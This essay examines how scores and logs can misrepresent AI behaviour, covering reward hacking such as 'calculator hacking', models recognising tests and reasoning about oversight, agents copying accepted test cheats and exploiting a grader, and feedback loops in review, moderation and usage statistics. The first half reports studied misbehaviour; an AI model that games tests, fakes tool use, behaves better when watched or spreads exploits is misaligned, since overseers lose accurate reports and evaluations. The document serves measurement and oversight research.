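Later research suggests that training on a score can affect much more than a model's tone. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined what OpenAI's o3 model does when human instructions conflict with the grading algorithm. The model strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency increased as training continued. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks also became far more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed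 this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a misbehaviour rate computed only from those chats would have missed the remaining misbehaviour.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which is harder for users to see than flattery. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and reports that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in its study of the GPT-5 series. Williams and colleagues found that it became much rarer in GPT-5.2, at 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns, and then more than tripled to 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

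OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A model may do this because, if training rewards browser use, a quick sum in the browser earns the reward without returning any web pages that it would have to cite. This explanation is an inference from the label and the classification.

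An auditor who counted tool calls would mistake calculator hacking for diligence. Suppose a log-based score is the share of factual answers for which the model used its browser. One model searches the web for 60 of 100 answers and scores 60%. Its successor searches for 40, does a pointless calculation in the browser for another 40, and scores 80%. The score rises by 20 percentage points even though the number of real searches falls by a third.

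To detect this, the log has to store what the model asked the tool to do and what the tool returned. Storing only the tool's name and the time of each call is cheaper and better for privacy, but a calculation then looks the same as a search in the log.

### Models that recognise a test

Scoring can also affect a model without training, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than with real users. This is a form of reactivity, like that of the workers who relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator was watching.

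Williams and colleagues compared how GPT-5.2 handled real ChatGPT conversations, replayed ones and several traditional tests. In a replay, the model writes a new reply to the opening part of a logged conversation. A separate GPT-5.2 call then classified each transcript as real use or a test. Other separate calls searched the model's private reasoning for explicit remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, the researchers' term for reasoning about the oversight process.

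| Source of the conversations | Detector labelled it a test | Model remarked on an alignment test | Model reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
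| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across the traditional tests, the detector correctly classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts. It relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations seem understandable, since they involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

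A simple worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate q when it believes the user is real, and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If d is the share of conversations that it takes for tests, its measured rate is

**q × (1 − d)**

With q at 1,000 per 100,000 turns and d equal to the detector's rates, the model would score 946 in real use, 949 in replays and at most 11 in the traditional tests. The traditional tests would therefore understate the real-use score by a factor of at least 86. The real-use score needs no correction for turns the model misclassified as tests, because it describes what users actually received.

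The actual effect is probably smaller. The detector was given the whole transcript and a direct question, whereas a model working on a mathematics problem may never consider whether it is being tested. On AIME, the detector was almost always right, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of cases. GPT-5.2 could also have recognised a test without mentioning it, which these methods would miss.

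The combined figure of 61.87% for scheming tests also depends heavily on how many conversations came from each test. About 6,000 of the roughly 10,000 conversations came from one test, which gave the model an opportunity to sabotage a safety evaluation, and the model reasoned about oversight in 96.47% of those. The rate was below 20% in 12 of the 15 tests, including three where it was zero. Giving each test equal weight lowers the average to about 18%, still around 150 times the rate in real use.

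There is some evidence that this reasoning affected the models' choices. Another model, acting as a monitor, rated its influence on each decision from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests, 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real use. Because these ratings are a model's judgements, a stronger test would remove the clues from the same tasks and check whether the behaviour changed.

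Scores from tests and from real use can also differ for reasons other than the model recognising a test. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of conversations sampled from an A/B test before release, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. Yet in a test that asked about missing images, GPT-5.2 was initially more likely than earlier models to make up an answer, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single integer, that didn't allow it to say the image was missing.

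These results favour scores from real use or replays for measuring common misbehaviour in ordinary chats. Tests are still necessary for dangers too rare to appear in a sample of conversations, but a low rate of misbehaviour on a test the model can recognise is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's logged work. If the log also records which work passed, it can change the agents' behaviour without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

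Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected the wrong answer, so a correct program always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code to satisfy particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents based on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which software had labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

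Agents seem to treat the label partly as permission to cheat. In one experiment, Vaid gave single agents an empty record and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

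A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A company that catches a cheat may need to remove it from the shared record as well as mark it as a failure, although Vaid did not test whether removal works.

The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid placed one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

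It is less clear how long the effect lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents given a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

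The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The figures do not measure how often such outbreaks start in practice, because most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

In a Google DeepMind experiment described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), cheating spread through a team of 100 agents without anyone planting it. The team correctly solved 37 of 71 open problems in its first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through the team's shared library and the remaining 34 problems were marked as solved. A log that counted solved problems would show the team's pace almost doubling, from about 39 an hour to about 76, when it switched from solving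 problems to exploiting the grader.

Copying also makes a misbehaviour rate less precise than it looks. Suppose a log covers 10,000 agents in teams of 16, and in each team either everyone cheats or nobody does. The log then contains only 625 independent observations, so the true margin of error is four times as wide as the margin the usual formula gives.

### Keeping a signal out of training

One way to keep a signal informative is not to train on it. Models trained against a monitor have sometimes kept misbehaving in ways the monitor no longer detects. Training can also make tests less informative. OpenAI notes that its tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool returns, came from the same data as the model's training. GPT-5.2 did extremely well on them, but that is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack.

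*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a signal that OpenAI uses only for searching. AI judges look through past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then consider whether the model did something wrong that might have caused it. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro in ambiguous terms, and the code deleted entire rows of data. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour.

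Sheahan writes that sentiment is "not treated as a goal or optimization target". If OpenAI rewarded models for keeping users cheerful, the models could learn to flatter people, as GPT-4o did, and users' good mood would become a poorer sign of good behaviour by the model.

The signal still shapes later models, because developers fix the problems it helps them find. Sheahan says that the findings can motivate safety work and describes the process as a "self-strengthening oversight loop". The loop is useful, but it favours problems that upset users and can easily miss harm to other people. In one conversation, for example, ChatGPT helped to write a possible scam message, and the judges found it only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

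Suppose the user's mood worsens in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the other 9,000. The first group then has 40 violations and the second has 180. Developers study the first group and make fixes that halve its violations but have no effect on the second. A score based on the first group falls by 50%, while total violations fall from 220 to 200, or about 9%. Both groups now have a violation rate of 2%, so a worsening mood no longer helps developers find violations, even though no model has trained on the mood signal.

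Keeping the signal out of training is still worthwhile. Reinforcement learning can reward any behaviour that improves the signal, including behaviour nobody has thought of, whereas when the signal is kept out of training, somebody has to identify a specific fault and decide how to correct it. After each round of fixes, developers can test whether the signal is still useful by having graders check a random sample of all conversations and comparing its violation rate with that of the conversations the signal selected.

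## How past scores decide what is recorded next

People cannot read every logged conversation, so companies tend to review most often where earlier reviews found trouble. Reviewers then find more trouble there, partly because they look there more often. If a company treats the new findings as a measure of where violations happen, it has reason to review the same users even more. The score can become less accurate this way even when nobody is gaming it.

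### Patrols that confirm their own forecasts

The clearest account of this feedback loop comes from research on predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen and police send patrols there. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) tested the algorithm behind PredPol, a product used in Los Angeles and other US cities. They ran it on 2010 reports of drug crime in Oakland, California (Science News, *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*). They compared its forecasts with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. The Markup (2021) reports that the software would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac fed the crimes that simulated patrols found back into the software, its forecasts moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use and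 kept sending police to the same places.

In HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum describes the study as a demonstration of how such software may amplify existing bias. The study does not show how often this happened in practice, because Lum and Isaac did not have forecasts that a police force had acted on. The Markup adds that few independent reviews of these products have been done, because the companies have not released their raw data.

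*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the result mathematically. It separates crimes that residents report from crimes that officers discover on patrol. Only the discovered crimes depend on where the software sends officers, so only they can contribute to the feedback loop. An AI provider likewise has both complaints from users and violations that its own reviewers find.

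### An urn model of account reviews

Suppose a provider divides its accounts into two groups of equal size, for example by country, and 5% of the accounts in each group break the rules. The provider keeps an urn with one ball for each violation it has found. The urn starts with 6 red balls for the first group and 4 blue balls for the second. Before each review, the provider draws a ball at random, puts it back, and reviews a random account from the group with that colour. If it finds a violation, it adds another ball of the same colour.

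Nothing in this process pulls the shares towards 50%. The next ball is red with probability 0.6, which would make the red share 7/11, and blue with probability 0.4, which would make it 6/11. The average of the two is

**0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6**

The expected share therefore stays at 0.6 however many reviews the provider carries out. The actual share varies at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that the final share in such an urn is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Here it is Beta(6, 4), with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. The final share has only about a 20% chance of falling between 45% and 55%. The second group has a 25% chance of ending up with most of the reviews, and the first group has a 9% chance of getting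 more than 80% of them.

A longer history makes the final share more predictable but no more accurate. If an urn started with 600 balls of one color and 400 of another, the first color's share would almost certainly end between 57% and 63%, so the old imbalance would become permanent.

The damage depends on how the provider computes its score. Suppose two groups have 10,000 accounts each, and the provider reviews 600 accounts in the first and 400 in the second. Reviewers find about 30 violations in the first group and 20 in the second. Dividing by the number of accounts gives rates of 0.3% and 0.2%, so the first group looks 50% worse. The provider gets the correct rate, 5% for both groups, if it divides by the number of reviews instead. But this works only if reviewers choose accounts at random within each group. If they choose the most suspicious accounts, the number of violations per review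 mostly measures how well they choose.

Ensign and colleagues prove that when the true rates differ, the group with the higher rate eventually gets all the reviews, even if the rates are 10% and 11%. This can take a very long time. Suppose both groups start with 5 balls and chance plays no part. If the rates are 5% and 10%, the higher-rate group would get 90% of the reviews after about 4,800 reviews. With rates of 10% and 11%, reaching that share would take more than 100 billion findings, and in practice luck in the early reviews would matter far more than the difference in rates.

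A provider that counts only recent findings could get there much sooner, because the old findings that kept it checking the other group expire. In one Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues removed each ball from the urn with a 1% probability every round. The simulation converged on all police going to the area with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, that area should have received 57% of police when paired with the second-busiest area and 61% when paired with a randomly chosen one.

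### Correcting for where reviewers looked

The remedy that Ensign and colleagues propose is to count a finding for less when reviewers were more likely to be looking. With 60% of reviews in the first group and 40% in the second, the provider divides each group's findings by its share of the reviews:

**first group: 30 / 0.6 = 50**

**second group: 20 / 0.4 = 50**

The corrected counts are equal, like the groups' true rates. If the second group's true rate were 6%, reviewers would find 24 violations there, and the corrected counts would be 50 and 60, still proportional to the true rates. Survey statisticians call this correction the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Ensign and colleagues mostly use a variant that discards findings at random. In this example, the provider would keep 40% of the first group's findings and 60% of the second's, leaving about 12 from each.

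In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn appeared to converge to the right shares. Filtering PredPol's input in the same way, without changing the software, made its forecasts fluctuate around the right ratio, though they remained noisy.

Complaints only partly correct this feedback effect. Suppose one group's violation rate is 10%, the other's is 5%, and the provider gives equal weight to complaints and reviewers' findings. Under Ensign and colleagues' formula, the urn settles with 73% of its balls representing the higher-rate group, which commits 67% of violations. This is much better than 100%, but it holds only if people report violations equally well in both groups. That is doubtful for chatbot misuse, because somebody who asks for help with a scam will not report the conversation, and the victim never sees it.

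No weighting can recover information about a group that nobody reviews. A provider can prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its reviews, say 10%, for accounts chosen at random, so that every group continues to be reviewed. A score computed from the random reviews alone needs no correction. The provider still has to keep those results separate or weight them, because if it puts all its findings into one urn, the group with the 10% rate still ends up with about 95% of the balls. OpenAI's published misbehaviour rates come from a uniform random sample of the eligible conversations, so this loop cannot distort which of them are graded.

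When violations are rare, reviewers must check many random samples to find one. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI, so 10,000 random prompts would contain about four examples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has used daily for over a year. A risk model makes suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, but every item keeps some chance of selection. The final estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance, so oversampling suspicious items doesn't inflate the result.

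For example, suppose a risk model marks 10,000 of a million conversations as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find 200 violations, then read 1,000 of the other 990,000 and find one. They read one in ten of the suspicious conversations, so the 200 findings represent about 2,000 violations. They read one in 990 of the rest, so the single finding there represents about 990. The estimated rate is therefore 2,990 per million, or about 0.3%, whereas 10% of the reviewed conversations contained violations. The estimate is imprecise because a third of it depends on one finding, and reviewers might easily have found none or three. Dobi and colleagues note that if the risk model gets worse, the estimate tends to become less precise but not biased.

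### A grader that never sees its own misses

A similar loop can form when a grader's flags determine what the next grader is trained on. Suppose a log contains 1,000 violations, 800 in ordinary conversations and 200 in translation requests. The grader flags 90% of the violations in ordinary conversations (720) and 30% of those in translation requests (60). Human reviewers check only flagged conversations and confirm all 780 violations, and the provider uses them to train the next grader. Translation requests account for 20% of the violations in the log but less than 8% of those in the training data. If the provider also uses unflagged conversations as examples of harmless text, it trains the new grader to ignore violations like the 140 missed in translation requests.

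The provider's reviewed data includes a violation only if the grader flagged it, so the provider's own figures would show the grader catching 100% of violations when it really catches 78%.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer for a case. A bank, for instance, never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here. One reason is that a fixed rule may give some kinds of case no chance of review, so there are no reviewed cases of those kinds to reweight. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation, policing and financial auditing among the fields where researchers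 have found the problem.

*Clio* (2024), which describes Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by subject, gives evidence of such misses in an AI service. Anthropic took a random sample of Claude conversations and had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was, independently of the company's safety classifiers. The two methods broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a group about writing a novel with extreme sexual and violent content. These percentages are approximate detection rates, since some conversations in each group may have been acceptable and a Claude model may have blind spots of its own. Anthropic could find these gaps only because it looked at conversations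 that its classifiers had not flagged.

Markov and colleagues used a similar safeguard when training OpenAI's moderation system. They chose some new training examples at random, some because the current model scored them as likely violations, and some because the model was most uncertain about them. The two targeted methods found up to 22 times as many violations as random selection, while the random examples kept part of the data representative of actual use.

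*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the weighting method to a Pinterest model that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers and lets the rest through. Gao, Wu and colleagues warn that retraining only on the posts reviewers see can amplify the model's blind spots, so the company also audits some of the posts that the model passes and records each one's chance of being audited. Suppose reviewers confirm 900 bad posts among those the model sent them, and an audit of 1% of the passed posts finds 3 more. Each of the 3 stands for 100, so the model missed about 300 of 1,200 bad posts, or 25%. Without the weights, the miss rate would appear to be 3 out of 903, or 0.3%.

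Gao and colleagues then used six months of records to compare two ways of choosing training data for monthly updates. With random selection, the average miss rate was 17.7% when the model passed the lower-scoring half of posts. With a mix of random, recent and uncertain cases, limited in how far it could differ from normal traffic, the rate was 13.3%. Both methods used the audits, so the comparison does not show how much worse retraining without audits would have been.

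Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that the damage can be as large as the model's range allows. In their example, every borrower would repay, but 90% belong to a type that the lender's current model rejects. The best available model would treat both types alike. Retraining only on accepted borrowers instead pushes the model to the opposite end of its range, where it gives the majority the highest default probability it can, even though no borrower has changed.

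One solution is for the lender to use what it knows about rejected applicants and assume the worst about what it doesn't know. If the lender knows that an applicant's chance of repaying is between 60% and 80%, it trains the model against the least favourable value in that range. The resulting error shrinks as the range narrows and as fewer cases go unobserved. In a simulated lending market, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. A provider could do the same for unflagged conversations, but it would need to review some at random to justify the range.

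### When the data respond to the rule

In the urn model, the provider's actions don't affect how the accounts behave. Often, however, a forecast changes the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, which makes default more likely. This differs from gaming because it can happen when nobody is trying to manipulate the forecast. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a navigation app can make its own forecast wrong by sending every driver down the fastest road.

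Let θ be the settings of a prediction rule, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once the rule is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the rule's error on a case z. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

**Stable: θ_S minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ_S)**

**Optimal: θ_O minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)**

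A stable rule is the best fit to the data it produces, so refitting it on that data changes nothing. An optimal rule has the lowest error when each rule is judged on the data it would produce. A company can check that a rule is stable using only the data from that rule, but to check that it is optimal, the company has to know what would have happened under every alternative. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this makes optimal rules much harder to find and verify.

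Companies commonly deal with changing data by refitting the rule again and again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a single stable rule if

**ε < γ / β**

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move, in Wasserstein distance, when the rule changes by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or the rule changes. The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is high, the error rises steeply on either side of the best setting, so new data cannot easily shift that setting. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds.

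Suppose a provider forecasts the number of violations per 10,000 conversations, θ, and assigns more reviewers when the forecast is higher, which deters some violations. Each month the provider replaces its forecast with the number that occurred, z. If the loss is (z − θ)²/2, its slope with respect to θ is θ − z, which changes one for one with both θ and z. Both β and γ are then 1, so refitting converges if ε is below 1.

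| Forecast | Weak response: z = 30 − 0.5θ | Strong response: z = 50 − 1.5θ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 22 | 22 |
| After 1 refit | 19 | 17 |
| After 2 refits | 20.5 | 24.5 |
| After 3 refits | 19.75 | 13.25 |
| After 4 refits | 20.13 | 30.13 |

Both cases start two violations away from a stable forecast of 20. Each refit halves that gap under the weak response (ε = 0.5) and makes it 50% larger under the strong one (ε = 1.5). In the strong case, the provider overreacts to a quiet month by withdrawing reviewers, then overreacts to the busy month that follows. An outsider could easily mistake these swings for changes in the users' intentions.

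Some systems have no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event never happens if the forecast is at least 0.5 and always happens if the forecast is lower, so repeated refitting makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

### Stable scores that are inaccurate or harmful

A stable score may match a record that is itself biased. Suppose there are always 40 violations per 10,000 conversations, but reviewers look harder when the forecast, θ, is high, so they record 10 + 0.5θ violations per 10,000. If the provider repeatedly refits the forecast to the record, both converge to 20. The forecast then matches the record every month, even though the provider misses half of the violations.

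Even with complete records, a stable rule may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the forecaster chooses a setting θ, the forecast is 0.5 + θ, and the chance of heads is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable setting is θ = 0.25, where the forecast and the true chance are both 75%. The setting with the lowest average squared error is θ = 1/3, where the forecast is 83% and the true chance is only 77%. That forecast is less accurate as a probability, but it lowers the average error overall because it makes the coin more predictable. A company that minimised prediction error could similarly lower its error by pushing people towards predictable behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good for them.

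When the data respond only slightly, the two solutions are close together. Perdomo and colleagues show that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the greatest rate at which the loss can change with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the only stable rule can also be the worst possible rule, even though refitting still converges.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops a framework for measuring uncertainty while such a loop is running and a company repeatedly refits its rule. It combines a small set of carefully labelled cases with a much larger unlabelled set. In an AI audit, the small set could be randomly chosen conversations that people have labelled carefully. If reviewers chose only flagged conversations, the unlabelled data would make the estimate look more precise without removing the bias from that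 selection.

### Loops in AI services

AI providers already use past flags to decide how closely to examine later use. According to OpenAI's help pages, an account with many recent requests that look risky for cybersecurity or biology may face extra checks on every request to certain GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects. The checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them. OpenAI does not say whether the extra checks can themselves produce flags that extend the period. If they can, the account is in much the same position as the first group in the urn model.

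Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes something closer to a complete feedback loop. The company may make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its rules, and may remove this setting after a period with few or no violations. Suppose the normal setting wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts and the sensitive one flags 3%. A user who sends 200 harmless prompts a month would get about two false flags under the normal setting and six under the sensitive one. If returning to normal required a month with fewer than five flags, false flags alone could keep the user on the sensitive setting. The loop would be much weaker if Anthropic counted only violations that a person had confirmed.

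Flags also affect which conversations are kept for later study. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company removes deleted chats within 30 days but may keep chats flagged as violations for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers organisations that otherwise have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing. Since June 2026, the company has kept their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days and then deleted them, unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires otherwise. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor who arrives two months later can check only whether the flags were correct, because the violations that the systems missed have been deleted.

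Human reviewers may never see the cases that classifiers miss. Microsoft's abuse reviewers see only conversations that its monitoring system has flagged or that form part of a suspicious pattern. An older Anthropic policy, *Data input controls and audit*, let the company train its safety team's models on flagged conversations but required the user's permission for most others. Such rules are reasonable for privacy, but they give the classifiers more examples of what they already catch. Random samples like the one in *Clio* can partly make up for this.

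Safety systems can also change which model appears in the log. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. Suppose GPT-5.2 normally handled a million requests, with 100 bad replies, and then received 10,000 rerouted requests with another 100. Its rate of bad replies would almost double, from 10 to 19.8 per 100,000, although the model itself had not changed. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect very little traffic and planned to judge most requests individually instead of restricting whole accounts. For some newer models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds.

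Rerouting is easier to account for when the provider discloses it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic at first silently reduced the quality of Claude Fable 5's help with training frontier language models. After protests, the company began openly sending these requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Under the silent policy, researchers comparing replies could have mistaken the restriction for a weakness in the model.

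Account bans change who remains in the log. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. A falling violation rate after such bans could mean that the service had become safer, that offenders had moved to another provider, or that they had opened new accounts and learned to avoid detection. The appeals also produce selective labels. About 3% succeeded, but fewer than 4% of banned accounts appealed, so the success rate does not show what share of all bans were mistaken.

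The providers' documents show that these mechanisms exist but do not report how much past flags inflate later ones. A provider could measure this by randomly choosing some accounts that had just reached the threshold and leaving them under normal checks, perhaps excluding the most dangerous subjects. Reviewers who did not know which accounts were which would then read an equal number of random conversations from these accounts and from the closely watched ones. If they found violations equally often in both groups, but the closely watched accounts had collected twice as many automated flags, the extra flags would come from the closer scrutiny.

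## Changes in record-keeping that look like changes in behaviour

A company that never looks at its past scores can still create a misleading trend by changing how it records use. The Anthropic Economic Index is a good example because Anthropic has published it since early 2025 and describes many of its changes of method, often in footnotes. One of its main measures is the share of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website, that are automated. Most of the others are augmented, meaning that people work on a task with Claude, ask for explanations or have Claude check their own work.

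*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) found that automated use had overtaken augmented use by August 2025. The next edition (Appel, Massenkoff et al., 2026) found that automated use had fallen behind again by November. Most automated conversations are "directive", meaning Claude completes the task with very little back-and-forth.

| Data from | Augmented | Automated | Directive only | What else had changed |
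|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | (first edition) |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% | New grader; web search and Research mode |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | New grader; file creation, memory and Skills |

The summer rise and autumn fall in these figures may partly reflect users becoming more willing, then less willing, to trust Claude with whole tasks, but Anthropic also changed how it measured this.

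### A new grader

Anthropic's grader is a Claude model, and the company tends to replace it when a newer one comes out. It used Sonnet 3.7 for the March 2025 edition and Sonnet 4 for the August data. Appel and colleagues therefore had Sonnet 3.7 label the August conversations as well. It classed 45% of them as automated, compared with 49% for Sonnet 4. The conversations were identical, so the whole difference comes from the grader. Automation rose from January's 41% by eight points using Sonnet 4's labels, but by only four using Sonnet 3.7's. The increase appears with both graders and across a wide range of occupations, so the conclusion that people were delegating more seems sound.

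The fall in November is harder to interpret because the grader had changed to Sonnet 4.5. The automated share dropped from 49% to 45%, the same size as the gap between the two graders in August. Appel and colleagues acknowledge the switch in a footnote and say that such effects tend to be modest, but they give no figure for this one. They also observe that the shift occurred across a broad range of occupations. This counts against a change in the mix of tasks, but a grader that applied a stricter definition of "directive" would also lower the share in every occupation.

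The directive share fell by seven points while the automated total fell by four. The other automated category, in which users give feedback as Claude carries out the task, must therefore have grown by about three points. People may have started giving more feedback, or Sonnet 4.5 may have detected feedback that Sonnet 4 missed.

Categories can change as well as graders. Anthropic matches conversations to occupations using O*NET, a US government database of jobs and their tasks. Anthropic's March 2026 edition reports that the share of computing and mathematical work had fallen by 18% since August 2025. The published figures show a smaller drop, from about 37% of Claude.ai conversations in August to 35% in the March edition. But a footnote mentions that the 35% is counted with the 2019 occupation codes instead of the 2010 ones. The reported 18% fall and the smaller drop would be consistent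 if the newer codes class more tasks as computing.

### New features and new products

Sometimes the log changes because the product can do something new. Between March and August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, and the share about internet and library research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. Appel and colleagues link these increases to the launch of web search in March and Research mode in April. Many of these users had presumably already been looking things up in search engines, where Anthropic had no record of it.

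New features may also explain part of the return to augmented use in November. Claude could by then create files, remember earlier conversations and follow reusable instructions called Skills, and Appel and colleagues suggest that these features encouraged people to stay involved. This is plausible, but the features arrived in the same interval as the new grader, so the published shares don't show how much of the change came from each.

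A different product can lead the same person to work differently. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic compares ordinary chats and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, with Claude Code, its coding agent. Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produce a blog post or article take at least 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's autonomy is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more of the same kinds of task.

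This gap is large compared with the changes over time. The autonomy score for Claude.ai rose from 3.38 in November 2025 to 3.41 in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. If a score covered both products, moving 8% of conversations from chat to Claude Code would raise it by the same 0.03 points. People who moved would really be delegating more, but this might be because of the tool's design and not because their trust had grown.

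### One job, several records

The ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai conversations fell from 24% in November 2025 to 19% in February 2026. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this as use becoming more diverse, and attributes part of it to programmers moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Their work then appears in the traffic of Anthropic's API, which software uses to send requests to Claude.

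A fairly small migration would be enough to produce the whole fall. Out of 1,000 conversations in November, 240 belonged to the ten most common tasks. If 62 of those moved to Claude Code and nothing else changed, 178 of the remaining 938 would belong to the top ten, or 19%. Usage of Claude.ai would look more diverse even though nobody had found a new use for it. In reality, other things did change. For example, personal questions became more common.

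The API's traffic became only slightly more concentrated in return, with its top-ten share rising from 32% to 33%. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls, and the grader labels each call as a separate task. A repair that creates one record in a chat might create three in Claude Code, for finding the fault, changing the code and testing it. This splitting spreads the work over more categories and gives coding more weight in the API's totals without any extra coding.

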